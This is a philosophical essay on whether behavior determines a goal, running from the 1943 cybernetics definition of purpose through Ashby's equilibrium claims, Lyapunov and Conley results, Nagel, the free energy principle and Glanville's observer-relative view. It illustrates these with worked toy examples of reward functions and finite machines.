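# Whether Behavior Determines a Goal: Triviality and Underdetermination in Ascribing Purposes

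## What it means to infer a goal from behavior

To infer a goal from behavior is to watch what a person, animal or machine does and conclude what it is trying to bring about. In everyday life, a driver sees a pedestrian lean toward the curb and concludes that the pedestrian wants to cross. Biologists say that a bird is luring a fox away from its nest, economists infer a shopper's preferences from a receipt, and computer scientists write programs that work out from a human demonstration which task the human had in mind. In each case the evidence is behavior, meaning whatever a system does that an outside observer could record, and the goal itself is not something the observer records.

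Philosophers have long asked whether something's behavior can support a conclusion about its goal. The question became fairly precise in the 1940s, when engineers began to build machines that chased things.

### A definition from 1943

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow wanted to bring purpose back into science. They argued that teleology, the explanation of things by their ends, had been discredited because people took it to mean that a later event causes an earlier one. They proposed to keep purpose and drop the backward causation. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces their essay to wartime work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast where an enemy plane would be when a shell reached it. He considers the essay central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things.

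Their method ignores the internal structure of the object under study. The observer notes only which outside events change the object (the input) and which changes the object makes in its surroundings (the output). They define behavior as any change of the object relative to its surroundings. Behavior is active if the object supplies the energy for its own response, and passive if the energy comes from elsewhere, as when somebody throws a stone. Active behavior is either purposeful or purposeless. It is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event.

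The definition depends on what "may be interpreted" means. It could mean that somebody could describe the behavior as goal-directed without contradicting anything observed, which is probably possible for any behavior. It could also mean that such a description is warranted, in which case the reader needs to know what warrants it. The companion definition makes matters worse, because it calls behavior purposeless when it "is not interpreted" as directed to a goal, which depends on what observers have actually done. Taken literally, this implies that a cat stalking a mouse behaves purposelessly if nobody is there to interpret its behavior.

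Rosenblueth and colleagues saw at least part of the problem. They granted that the vagueness might seem to make the distinction useless, and they called the definition "operationally largely meaningless". They kept the concept because of examples. Someone who lifts a glass of water to drink chooses the purpose, and the muscle movements follow without the person choosing them or their order. Purpose in such a case, they wrote, is "a physiological fact", not a matter of arbitrary interpretation. They considered some machines purposeful and others not. A clock runs in an orderly way but moves toward no particular final condition. A gun may serve somebody's purpose, but hitting a target is not intrinsic to what it does, since one can also fire it at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is intrinsically purposeful.

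Most readers will probably sort these cases the same way, but it is harder to see how the official method could, because it ignores what happens inside the drinker. The drinker knows the purpose by introspection, and a physiologist would look for it in the drinker's body.

Negative feedback gives a narrower and sharper definition of goal-directed behavior, but the goal still depends on the observer's interpretation. A device works by negative feedback when the gap between its present state and its goal steers it. A torpedo, for example, detects how far off course it is and turns to reduce the error. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" reserves the word "teleological" for purposeful behavior of this kind. It classes a snake's strike as purposeful but non-teleological, because the strike is too fast to be corrected on the way. The paper defines the error as the distance from "the final state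 interpreted as the purpose", so an observer who picks a different final state will compute a different error from the same track.

### Taylor's objection and the 1950 reply

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Richard Taylor (1950), a philosopher at Brown University, went through the 1943 essay's definitions one at a time. He pointed out that if behavior is any change relative to surroundings, a perfectly static object exhibits behavior as long as other objects move around it. The essay also did not define "correlation", so Taylor took the word in its ordinary sense, in which two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation. He also mentioned a stricter sense, a constant relation, and one of his illustrations was the hands of a clock, a machine that the 1943 essay had ruled out.

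Together these remarks make the definition exclude very little, because everything stands in some relation to something. A boulder that has rolled to the foot of a hill has reached a definite spatial relation with the hill. If that is enough for a goal, and an observer is free to interpret the descent as directed to it, then the boulder had the goal of reaching the foot of the hill. The 1943 scheme still excludes this case, but only because it requires purposeful behavior to be active, whereas the boulder was moved by gravity.

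Taylor challenges the energy requirement with the example of a compass needle that swings back to north after someone pushes it away. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*. According to von Glasersfeld (1990), in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, they classed the needle's motion as passive but found it desirable to regard it as purposeful, with the final resting orientation as the goal. This concession removes the energy requirement, which makes it difficult to say why the boulder's motion should not count as purposeful too.

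Rosenblueth and Wiener conceded so much because they held that an observer must be able to recognize purpose from the act, without studying or guessing at the structure of the thing that acts. One passage of their reply, quoted in *The Things We Do*, a later book on feedback control, describes a car chasing a man. Either a person or a set of sensors and mechanical controls may be steering the car. If the car moves the same way in both cases, an observer of the car has no ground for calling one chase purposeful and the other not. This position is consistent, but it requires them to count the compass needle as purposeful too.

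Von Glasersfeld thought the needle a misleading example. The magnetic field alone determines where it comes to rest, as the wind determines the direction of a weather vane, whereas a true feedback device compares the incoming signal with an internal reference value. That is a good reason to treat a thermostat and a compass differently, but an observer has to look inside the device to find this difference, and the question here is how much can be inferred from behavior alone.

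### A device in a corridor

For example, a device stands in a corridor of three cells, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right. At each step it presses one of three buttons: Left, Stay or Right. Left and Right move it one cell in that direction, unless a wall blocks it. The device presses Right in cells 1 and 2 and Stay in cell 3. What goal can we infer from this behavior?

In the theory of sequential decisions, a *state* is the situation at a given step, here the cell the device occupies, and an *action* is what the device does there, here a press. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state. With three possible presses in each of three cells, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible policies, and the device has one of them.

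A policy fully describes a system's behavior in one environment, and it usually contains more than an observer has seen. If the device starts in cell 2, it moves to cell 3 and stops, and the observer never learns what it would have done in cell 1. A system's actual behavior is what it did, and its counterfactual behavior is what it would do in other circumstances. The policy covers counterfactual behavior for every starting cell in this corridor, but not for a corridor with four cells.

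Goals enter as numbers. A *reward function* gives a number to each step, that is, to a state, an action and the state that follows, and the agent is supposed to make the total as large as possible. Later steps usually count for less. The *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies each later step's reward once more than the step before. For the corridor it is 0.9, so that a reward of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 a step later and 0.81 the step after that. A device that earns 1 at every step for ever then collects

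1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

Without discounting, the sum would be infinite and awkward to compare with other infinite sums. An *optimal policy* is one whose total is at least as high as any other policy's from every starting state.

A *utility function* is more general. It assigns a number to each outcome or whole history, with higher numbers for those the agent prefers. The discounted total of rewards is one utility function over histories. Others can't be broken down into rewards for individual steps, such as one that ranks a history higher if the device visits cell 2 an even number of times.

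The obvious answer is that the device wants to be in cell 3. The corresponding reward function gives 1 for every step that ends in cell 3 and 0 for every other step. We can check this answer by letting the device make any first press and then return to the policy the observer recorded. The total rewards are as follows.

| Starting cell | Left first | Stay first | Right first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 9 |
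| 2 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

A different first press does not beat the recorded one in any cell, and for a problem of this kind that is enough to show that the whole policy is optimal. It is not the only optimal policy, because the device could press Right against the wall forever in cell 3 and do just as well.

So the obvious answer fits, but so does another. Suppose the device's goal is to be as far to the right as possible, and the reward for each step is the number of the cell where the step ends. The recorded policy then collects 29 from cell 1 and 30 from cells 2 and 3, and again no other policy does better. We can't tell the two goals apart from what the device does in the three-cell corridor. But if somebody added a fourth cell at the right-hand end, a device with the first goal should stop in cell 3, and a device with the second should go on.

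### Two separate problems

The boulder and the corridor device illustrate different problems that are easy to confuse. The boulder suggests the *triviality claim*, that every behavior can be described as pursuing some goal, so such a description rules nothing out. The corridor device raises the possibility of *underdetermination*, where several different goals fit all the behavior equally well.

Counting policies shows that triviality and underdetermination can each occur without the other. Suppose first that the only possible goals are being in cell 1, being in cell 2 and being in cell 3, each with a reward of 1 for every step that ends in that cell. Two policies are optimal for cell 1, because Stay and Left do equally well at the wall. One is optimal for cell 2, and two are optimal for cell 3. Each of these five policies is optimal for exactly one goal, so there is no underdetermination.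 The other 22 of the 27 policies are optimal for none of the three, so there is no triviality either. For instance, a device that presses Right in cell 1 and Left in cell 2 moves back and forth between them forever, which none of the three goals explains.

If we add the goal "as far to the right as possible" to the list, the same 22 policies still have no goal, so ascribing a goal still excludes most behavior. But two goals now fit the corridor device, so we have underdetermination without triviality. The reverse happens if we replace the list with 27 goals, each of which rewards exactly the presses of one policy. Every policy then has exactly one goal, so ascribing a goal is trivial but not underdetermined. An observer who allows every possible reward function faces both problems.

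If the triviality claim is true, a listener learns nothing about a device from being told that it has a goal. Underdetermination doesn't affect the statement that the device has a goal, but it undermines any statement of what the goal is. Someone who has to predict the device's behavior in a four-cell corridor needs to know what the goal is. The counting also suggests that the answer to either problem will depend on which goals the observer allows as candidates.

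### Two conclusions

Suppose that both problems are genuine. There are still two quite different things to conclude about purposes.

The first is that purposes are *observer-relative*, meaning that a system has a purpose only relative to some observer's interests or way of describing it. For example, one gardener may consider a dandelion a weed while another grows it to eat, and studying the plant more closely won't settle whether it is a weed. If goals are observer-relative in the same way, two observers who ascribe different goals to the corridor device need not disagree about the device.

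The second is that a purpose is a fact about the system which behavior alone does not reveal. Someone who knows only that a rectangular field covers 12 hectares cannot work out its width, but the field still has one, and anyone who also knows the length can calculate it. Statisticians would say that the width is not *identifiable* from the area, meaning that the data do not fix it without a further assumption. If goals are like widths, observers who name different goals for the corridor device cannot all be right, even if no record of its presses will show who is wrong.

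The 1943 essay leans both ways. "May be interpreted" suggests the first conclusion and "a physiological fact" the second. Later writers have mostly taken a side, or have tried to show that one of the two problems is less serious than it looks. The main claims are these:

- Every stable system, W. Ross Ashby's pendulum included, seeks its equilibrium, the state that it does not leave unless something disturbs it.
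- The observer supplies the purpose, and the system on its own has none.
- Maximizing a utility function is no sign of a goal, since some utility function fits any behavior.
- Even the complete policy of a perfect maximizer is compatible with many reward functions.
- Observers can infer goals once they state their assumptions, including assumptions about the *planner*, the process that turns a reward function into a policy, errors and biases included.
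- A preference for simple explanations cannot do the work of those assumptions, and observers need value judgments as well.
- A goal is real where ascribing it makes a system's behavior predictable.
- Watching a system in new environments can single out a goal that one environment leaves open.

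## Ashby's claim that stable systems seek their equilibrium

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and early cybernetician, wanted to explain how a brain could be a machine and still behave in ways that suit the animal it belongs to. He answered that adaptation is a kind of stability. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) observed that a stable system, when displaced from rest and released, moves in whichever direction brings it back. He pointed out that even a pendulum matches its response to the disturbance, which some people had thought only living things did. It develops a force to the left when moved right, and to the right when moved left. Ashby wrote that a mediaeval scientist would have said the pendulum seeks the centre, and would thereby have recognized that a stable system's behavior can be described as "goal-seeking". He accepted this description "without introducing any metaphysical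 implications".

His other examples are closer to what most people would call goal-seeking. A thermostat brings a bath to the temperature someone sets. A radar-controlled searchlight turns to reduce the angle between its beam and an aircraft, and follows if the aircraft swerves. An automatic anti-aircraft gun uses echoes from the plane and from the gun's own bursting shells to bring the next burst closer to the plane. Ashby held that nobody could tell this gun from a human-operated one by its behavior. Rosenblueth and Wiener had made a similar claim about the car chasing a man.

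He called such devices "error-controlled", meaning that they work by negative feedback, and added that in these examples somebody can change the resting state from outside, for instance by turning a dial. But somebody can also change a pendulum's resting state by moving its pivot, so this feature does not distinguish a thermostat from a pendulum.

### From stable systems to all systems

In 1952 the claim covered only stable systems, and many systems are not stable. A thermostat with one component fitted backwards responds to a small rise in temperature with more heating, so the bath gets further and further from the set temperature. Ashby thought that a thermostat assembled at random has only an even chance of being stable, and that the odds usually get worse as more variables affect one another. So a description of a machine as goal-seeking, in this sense, could be false.

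Whether Ashby's claim is false depends partly on which variables someone chooses to record and which region of possible states they choose. Under his definition, a system's path from a given state is stable if it never leaves that region. His example is a square card balanced on one edge, which is unstable if nudged at right angles to the edge and, at least in theory, stable if nudged along it. Everyone who makes the same choices gets the same answer from the definition. Ranulph Glanville, a later cybernetician, used stability to argue that the observer supplies the purpose.

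The definition is also too weak for the claim about goal-seeking, because a path that never leaves a region need not return to any particular place in it. If someone moves a marble 2 centimetres across a level tray, its path is stable by Ashby's definition, but the marble stays where they put it instead of going back. A frictionless pendulum also counts as stable, but it swings back and forth through the centre and never settles there. Ashby needed the stronger property of *asymptotic stability*, in which a system stays near its equilibrium after a small disturbance and also approaches it in the long run.

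By 1960 Ashby had dropped the restriction to stable systems. In the summary of the second edition, which the statistician Cosma Shalizi quotes in his notebook entry *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, Ashby wrote that "all isolated state-determined dynamic systems are selective" and go toward equilibrium from wherever they start. A system is state-determined if its present state fixes what it does next.

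In *Principles of the self-organizing system*, Ashby (1962) argued that systems in general go to equilibrium and that most of a system's states are not equilibria. A system going to equilibrium therefore moves from a larger number of states to a smaller number, rejecting the states it leaves and keeping the one it stays in. He disagreed with the common view that machines cannot select, concluding that "every machine, as it goes to equilibrium, performs the corresponding act of selection". Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization* reproduces this short passage.

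The premise that systems in general go to equilibrium needs support. In the 1952 preface, Ashby had argued for it on the grounds that unstable things tend to destroy themselves, so stable things replace them. His homeostat worked similarly. When its essential variables went out of bounds, it reset its own connections at random and kept a setting that held the variables within bounds. This explains why machines that keep changing their own rules end up stable, but it is less clear why a machine whose rules never change should go to equilibrium.

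### A machine with six states

If the machine has finitely many states, Ashby's premise is almost a theorem. Suppose it has N states, and each state determines the next. After N steps it has passed through N + 1 states, counting the first, so at least one state has occurred twice. Whatever followed the first occurrence must also follow the second, so from then on the machine either stays in one state or repeats a cycle.

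We can call a state *final* if the machine returns to it after starting there. Let d be the number of steps the machine takes from its current state to reach its first final state. Each step from a state that is not final reduces d by exactly 1. From a final state, the machine can only stay there or move to another final state, so d remains 0. Every finite deterministic machine therefore minimizes at least one quantity, d.

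The following machine has six states.

| State | Next state | Steps left (d) |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 2 |
| B | C | 1 |
| C | D | 0 |
| D | C | 0 |
| E | B | 2 |
| F | F | 0 |

This machine also selects in Ashby's sense. If it can start in any of its six states, it can be only in B, C, D or F after one step, and only in C, D or F after two.

However, we calculated d from the list of what the machine does. There are 6⁶ = 46,656 deterministic machines with six states, and each minimizes its own d, so someone who learns only that a machine minimizes such a quantity learns nothing about it. This is a provable form of the triviality claim, and it also applies to the corridor device. A device that goes back and forth between cells 1 and 2 had no goal on the earlier list, but by this method it has already reached its goal of going back and forth.

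The proof makes it trivial to say that a machine has a goal of this sort, but specifying which d it minimizes still excludes nearly all machines. For the d in the table, A and E must both go to B, since B is the only state with one step left. B can go to C, D or F, and those three can follow one another in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. That leaves 3 × 6 = 18 of the 46,656 possible machines.

Even so, the machine also minimizes quantities other than d. If we add 100 to the value of d at F, every step still leaves the value the same or lowers it, because no path connects F with the other five states. The machine's behavior therefore does not determine whether F is a better or worse outcome for it than the cycle of C and D.

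The theorem also falls short of what Ashby wanted in two ways. First, "equilibrium" has to include cycles, because about a third of the 46,656 machines (5⁶ = 15,625) have no state in which they stay put. Ashby probably wouldn't have minded, since he had already noted in 1952 that many thermostats settle into a steady oscillation. The second and more serious problem is that every state of a machine may already be final. If A leads to B, B to C and so on until F leads back to A, then d is 0 everywhere. The same is true of all 720 machines in which no two states share a successor. These machines reject no states, and they minimize d only in the sense that it is always 0.

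### Lyapunov functions and Conley's theorem

The continuous counterpart of d is a *Lyapunov function*, which the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced in 1892. It assigns a number to each state near an equilibrium. The number is lowest at the equilibrium and never rises along the system's path. If such a function exists, the equilibrium is stable. If the number also falls everywhere except at the equilibrium, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. Finding such a function lets one prove stability without solving the equations of motion.

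For a pendulum of length L, let θ be the angle from the vertical and ω the rate at which the angle changes. Gravity and friction change ω at the rate −(g/L) sin θ − kω, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and k measures the friction. The energy, leaving out a constant factor, is

E = ½ω² + (g/L)(1 − cos θ),

and differentiating it along the pendulum's path gives

dE/dt = −kω².

Friction reduces the pendulum's energy whenever the bob is moving. The loss stops for an instant at each end of a swing, but the bob cannot stay there, so after any small displacement the pendulum ends up hanging at rest. In this precise sense, the pendulum could be said to seek the centre.

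Energy is a quantity that physicists had other reasons to care about. In general there need not be one. The converse theorems, which José Luis Massera and Jaroslav Kurzweil proved in various forms in the 1940s and 1950s, show that every asymptotically stable equilibrium has some Lyapunov function, given mild conditions on the equations. When disturbances die away exponentially, one can build it by adding up the squared distance from equilibrium over the system's whole future. For a quantity x that shrinks at the rate dx/dt = −x, the future values are xe^(−t), and the sum is

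V(x) = ∫ x²e^(−2t) dt = x²/2,

taken from now to infinity. V falls as time passes for the same reason that d does, because there is less left to add up. And as with d, we have to know the behavior before we can construct the function.

The American mathematician Charles Conley removed the assumption of stability in *Isolated Invariant Sets and the Morse Index* (1978). His theorem applies to any continuous flow on a compact space, which roughly means any system that moves smoothly and stays within bounds. A state is *chain recurrent* if the system can return to it with the help of nudges, however small and far apart the nudges are required to be. These states correspond to the final states of a finite machine. Conley proved that some continuous function falls along every path outside the chain recurrent states and is constant on each group of them that the system can move among with such nudges.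 This theorem is about as close as any mathematical result to Ashby's statement of 1960.

### Systems that never settle

A system can satisfy the theorem without going toward anything. The six-state machine that goes round in a circle is one example, and the frictionless pendulum is another. Setting k to 0 gives dE/dt = 0, so the pendulum's energy never falls. The pendulum repeats its swing forever and every state is recurrent, so Conley's function has the same value everywhere.

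Shalizi makes the same objection. He considers Ashby's summary an overstatement, because chaotic Hamiltonian systems can wander over nearly all of their possible states. Hamiltonian systems include mechanical systems without friction, and Liouville's theorem shows why they can't settle. The motion may stretch and fold a cloud of possible states, but it never changes the cloud's volume, so the cloud can't shrink onto an equilibrium. Shalizi still thinks Ashby's idea has merit. He suggests replacing "equilibrium" with "attractor", a set of states that nearby paths approach, and then working out where the results break down. That would cover cycles and chaotic systems with friction, but not Hamiltonian systems, which have no attractors in this sense because the volume can't shrink.

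In a 1961 entry in *Volume 22 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*, Ashby recorded an example of a Newtonian system that does not converge, by Liouville's theorem, but may show strong convergence "if seen by a simpler observer". A pendulum in air illustrates the idea. An observer who records only the bob's angle and speed sees it come to rest, while one who tracked the bob and every molecule of air would see no convergence, because that full system obeys Liouville's theorem.

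So whether a system has an equilibrium to seek can depend on which variables the observer chooses. This dependence is limited, because the bob does come to rest, and the person tracking the molecules can work that out from their own records. But a theorem about all dynamic systems therefore cannot by itself establish that a given physical object has an equilibrium.

### Nagel's attempt to exclude the pendulum

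The philosopher Ernest Nagel thought that a good account of goal-directed behavior should not count a pendulum as goal-directed. He proposed such an account in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and defended it in the lectures *Teleology Revisited* (1977). In his view, a goal-directed system maintains or reaches some condition because a change in one of its variables makes up for a change in another. He required these variables to be independent, meaning that the laws of nature do not make the value of one at a given moment determine the value of the other at that moment.

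The pendulum seems to fail this test, because its correction isn't independent of the disturbance. If someone pulls a 1-metre pendulum 10 centimetres to one side and lets go, it accelerates back at about 0.98 metres per second squared, and no other value is possible at that displacement.

If the condition is to make the distinction Nagel wanted, a thermostat should satisfy it. In one that Ashby describes, a capsule swells as it warms and moves a lever that controls the gas. Suppose the setting is 37 °C and the bath is at 35 °C. Once the lever has had time to move, the flame can be low only if somebody clamps the tap or something breaks. In a thermostat that is working properly, then, the temperature fixes the flame about as firmly as a pendulum's displacement fixes the force on it. Nagel could reply that the laws of nature allow broken thermostats, but they also allow pendulums on the Moon,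 where the same displacement produces an acceleration of only about 0.16 metres per second squared.

There seems to be a real difference between the two, since someone can disconnect the lever without changing the bath or the burner, whereas a pendulum has no separate part that makes the correction. But finding this difference requires taking the device apart, or at least interfering with it.

Another difficulty is that the result depends on which variables one lists. A pendulum's position does not fix its velocity, since one can release it from any position at any speed. Position and velocity are therefore two independent variables, and changes in one are followed by changes in the other that bring the pendulum back to the centre. Ashby's own test for feedback is to hold every other variable constant, try different values of one, and see whether a second then behaves differently. By this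 test, position affects how velocity changes and velocity affects how position changes, so the pendulum contains a feedback loop just as the thermostat does.

A defender of Nagel can say, probably rightly, that the velocity is just the rate at which the displacement is changing and not a correction. But then we need to know what counts as a correction before we can apply the condition, which was supposed to help us decide that.

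### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free energy principle* is the current version of Ashby's claim. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the principle that any dynamical system can be interpreted as performing Bayesian inference about its environment, which means updating probabilities in light of evidence. If the principle is correct, a system that merely persists also behaves as though it were forming and testing beliefs.

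The argument starts from a system subject to random disturbances that has settled into a steady state, so that it spends a fixed proportion of its time in each region of its possible states. Let p(x) be the resulting probability density of state x. The *surprisal* of x is S(x) = −ln p(x), which is high for states the system rarely visits. In the simplest case, one can write the part of the motion that is not random as

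dx/dt = (Q − Γ)∇S,

where ∇S is the direction in which surprisal rises fastest. The matrix Γ represents the strength of the random disturbances and produces motion toward lower surprisal. The matrix Q produces *solenoidal* flow, which circulates among states of equal surprisal, like water going round a basin. Because circulation leaves S unchanged, this part of the motion changes S at the rate −∇S·Γ∇S, which is never positive.

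Surprisal is therefore a Lyapunov function for the motion without the noise. But we obtained surprisal by recording where the system spends its time, so its decrease means only that the system tends toward the places where it spends its time. This is no more informative than the step that produced d.

The later steps of Friston's argument add content. He divides the states into internal states, external states and a *Markov blanket* between them. Once we know the values of the blanket variables, knowing the internal states gives us no further information about the external ones. He then treats the internal states as encoding a probability distribution over the external states. *Variational free energy* is the surprisal plus a non-negative term that measures how far this encoded distribution is from the actual distribution of external states given the blanket states. Unlike the six-state machine,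 a system that keeps free energy low therefore has internal states that track its surroundings.

Aguilera and colleagues tested these later steps on some of the easiest cases, linear systems with weak coupling and random noise. They found that the blanket condition and the restrictions on solenoidal flow hold only for a narrow range of parameters. The system and its environment must affect each other in about the same way, a symmetry between perception and action that is unusual in living things. The argument also treats the change in the average state as if it were the average of the changes, but they showed that the two differ even in linear systems unless the system's history effectively no longer matters.

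Defenders of the free energy principle answered specific criticisms. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, acknowledged the ambiguity about averages and discussed the critics' proposal for a better reading of the equations, but thought the critics had misinterpreted how surprisal, free energy, and their slopes and minima are related. *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) argues that a lack of solenoidal coupling between external and other states was never a strict criterion for being a system, so its rarity does not count against the principle.

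Heins and Da Costa, in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (2022), worked out when the absence of direct influence between inside and outside implies a Markov blanket. It does not always do so, because earlier blanket states may have affected both sides and left a correlation that the present blanket states do not account for. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) gives examples from two standard models, a pair of coupled chaotic systems and a network of interacting spins. The critics seem to have been right on this technical point, and the defenders have mostly responded by stating the conditions more carefully.

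Other critics complain that the principle is too easy to satisfy. Raja and colleagues (2021), in *The Markov blanket trick*, argued that it simply extends Bayesian inference to every domain by drawing blankets around things. The title of one reply, *One person's modus ponens* (2022), alludes to how people can agree that a conclusion follows but disagree about whether it is absurd. Bruineberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, distinguished two uses of "Markov blanket". Statisticians use it for a property of a model. For example, if rain makes people slip only by wetting the pavement, the state of the pavement is a blanket between rain and slipping, and nobody concludes that the pavement perceives the rain. Friston's followers use it for a physical boundary between an agent and the world. Bruineberg and colleagues argued that moving from the first use to the second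 requires philosophical assumptions beyond the mathematics.

Friston has accepted part of this. In a 2018 interview he compared the free energy principle to Hamilton's principle of stationary action in physics, and said that it cannot be falsified, though one can ask whether a particular system conforms to it. This is reasonable, but the empirical content is then in the model of each system rather than in the principle. The fact that the principle applies to a bacterium would therefore be no evidence that the bacterium has goals.

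The two groups of critics are attacking different versions of the claim. Under the strict conditions that Aguilera and colleagues examined, the principle excludes many systems, so it is neither trivial nor universal. Under looser conditions, it covers nearly everything and so implies little. Beck and Ramstead (2025) help show what a looser version covers. In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, they developed an algorithm that finds blankets in data, including blankets that move or exchange matter with their surroundings. It picked out the parts of a simulated cell, but it also worked on Newton's cradle (the desk toy with swinging steel balls) and a burning fuse, which few people would say are trying to do anything.

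## The view that the observer supplies the purpose

Second-order cyberneticists concluded that if people can describe nearly everything as seeking an equilibrium, the seeking is part of the description, and an observer supplies whatever purpose a system has. Maturana and Varela similarly denied that living systems have any purpose apart from an observer's account of them. A different response is to ask for a stricter definition of goal-seeking.

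Glanville (2004), in *The purpose of second-order cybernetics*, says the movement began between about 1968 and 1975 and links it mainly with Heinz von Foerster of the University of Illinois. Von Foerster (1979), in *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*, called the older subject the cybernetics of observed systems and the new one the cybernetics of observing systems. Ashby and other founders had already accepted that modelling is subjective, as *Second-Order Cybernetics* points out, so the change was less abrupt than these names suggest. The 1943 definition of purposeful behavior also allowed for the new view. Von Foerster, in *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, took its phrase "may be interpreted as directed" to mean that such systems look as if they pursued a purpose.

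### Glanville's argument

Ranulph Glanville gave the most explicit argument for the view in *A Ship without a Rudder* (1997). He begins with a yacht that holds a stable course toward a buoy and a thermostat that keeps a temperature stable. In both cases we judge the stability against something, which Glanville calls the goal. The goal may stand still, like the buoy, or move, like a plane with a missile chasing it.

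However, a goal that keeps moving is a poor reference point. Glanville concludes that the goal must be stable too, and since we judge stability against a goal, "every goal must have a goal of its own". The chain of goals can go on forever, or a goal can be its own goal. The system and the goal can also serve as each other's reference, as if someone plotted the yacht's position from the buoy and the buoy's from the yacht.

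Glanville then argues that if stability requires a goal, anyone who calls a system stable has to assume that it has one, even when none is visible. A living thing that simply goes on living has no external goal, such as a buoy, so the observer has to place the goal inside it. Glanville says it does not matter whether the system "actually" has a goal there, because nobody can get inside a system to check while remaining outside it.

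The last extension covers everything we can talk about. To talk about a system, we have to recognize it from one moment to the next. Glanville counts this continuity as stability, so the system must have an assumed goal. Such a system may do anything, since its stability requires only that it continue to exist. To an outsider its behavior may well look random, in the mathematical sense that no description of it is shorter than the full record. The ship without a rudder is such a system. It appears to wander, but it is stable with respect to a goal that nobody can see.

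We can set out the argument as follows:

1. People judge a system to be stable only by reference to a goal.
2. A goal can serve as a reference only if it is itself stable.
3. Every goal therefore has a goal of its own (from 1 and 2).
4. Anyone who calls a system stable must assume that it has a goal, inside it if none is visible outside (from 1).
5. Nobody can talk about a system unless it appears stable, at least while they are talking.
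6. Anyone who talks about a system must therefore assume that it has a goal, even if its behavior looks random (from 4 and 5).
7. An observer decides that a system is stable, and decides what to treat as the system and what to treat as the goal.
8. The observer therefore determines the goal, "including that it is a goal" (from 6 and 7).

Step 2 is doubtful, because a missile can chase a plane however much the plane swerves, as long as it is settled which plane it is chasing. But the conclusion doesn't depend on step 2. The endless chain of goals is a problem only for someone who hopes to trace a goal back to a reference point that needs no observer.

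### Pask and von Foerster on stipulating a purpose

Gordon Pask, a British cybernetician, had given the observer a similar role in a 1969 paper on extending the meaning of "goal". Von Glasersfeld quotes its starting point, that any theory begins with an observer who selects one model from a collection of abstract models. Someone who uses the model as a blueprint for a machine gives the machine what Pask calls a purpose *for* it, while someone who uses a model to explain an existing organism describes a purpose *of* the organism. Pask added that a system with a purpose for it also has a purpose *in* it.

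Von Glasersfeld gives the example of a cigarette lighter. A smoker designs a device to light cigarettes, so the purpose exists before the device and is then built into it. Archaeologists who later dig up the lighter and get a flame from it may decide that its purpose was to make flames. That purpose belongs to their description of the lighter, and they could be wrong about what the smoker had in mind.

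Von Foerster reports a related distinction of Pask's between two ways an observer can enter a system. The observer stipulates the system's purpose in a first-order stipulation and his own purpose in a second-order one. Von Foerster cared about this distinction for ethical reasons. He warned that if people do not stipulate their own purposes, somebody else will do it for them, and they will have an excuse to say that they only obeyed orders.

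This warning makes sense only if the purposes people give themselves differ from those others ascribe to them. Suppose an officer says that a soldier's purpose is to hold a bridge, but the soldier has already decided to desert. Von Foerster would presumably not consider the officer's description as good as the soldier's.

### Goals that von Glasersfeld kept

Ernst von Glasersfeld was a radical constructivist: he thought people can know the world only as they experience it and can conclude nothing about a world beyond experience. He therefore agreed that observers construct purposes, at least the descriptive kind, but he said the same about causes. To notice a change, a person has to compare two moments and treat something as the same thing in both, but different in some respect. The person then looks for something else in the earlier moment to hold responsible for the difference, and calls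 that the cause. On this account, being constructed doesn't make a purpose any more suspect than a cause.

Von Glasersfeld thought that some goals belong to the organism itself rather than coming from an onlooker. A toddler who has touched a hot stove avoids it the next time, so something in the toddler must count the burn as a bad result, however unconsciously. A prisoner planning an escape has some idea of life outside and makes that idea his own goal. Von Glasersfeld also cites Gerd Sommerhoff's observation that a rat which has learned its way through a maze to food will swim there if someone floods the maze. One would expect this from the rat's goal of reaching the food, but not from a list of its earlier leg movements.

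He based the mechanism on William Powers's account of negative feedback, in which a system has an internal reference value, unlike a compass needle. An investigator can therefore look for a way of sensing the present state and a way of comparing it with a representation of the desired one. The user sets a thermostat's reference value, but the value is then in the thermostat.

Glanville would object that opening a system up turns it into something else, and he compares this to killing an animal to find out what made it alive. That is a fair worry about some biological experiments, but we can learn about a thermostat's reference value without dismantling it, by turning the dial while it is running and seeing whether the room settles at a different temperature. Von Glasersfeld would say that the dial and the temperature are also part of our experience. Even so, experience gives us a reason to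 distinguish a goal that a device contains from one that an onlooker merely finds it convenient to ascribe.

### Whether "stable" means only "recognizable"

The word "stable" changes meaning between steps 1 and 5. In step 1 it applies to yachts and thermostats, which correct their deviations from a reference. In step 5 a system is stable if it is "recognisable", which Glanville explains as a continuity of existence in our observing. A system can have one property without the other. Ashby's thermostat with a component fitted backwards is unstable, but anyone watching can recognize it as the same thermostat throughout.

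If "stable" means correcting deviations, step 5 is false, because we have just talked about the faulty thermostat. If it means recognizable, step 5 is true but step 1 loses its support. To judge whether a yacht is on course, we have to know where it is going, but we can recognize it as the same yacht without knowing that. The argument still works if "having a goal" means only being recognizable, but then step 6 is true by definition. Glanville comes close to accepting this when he calls the inference from stability to a goal "simply an extension of the definition".

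Glanville's internal goal is also less informative than the quantities that Ashby's machines minimize. Naming one of those quantities can rule out nearly all other machines, whereas Glanville's goal rules out none, because it is invisible and so nobody can name it.

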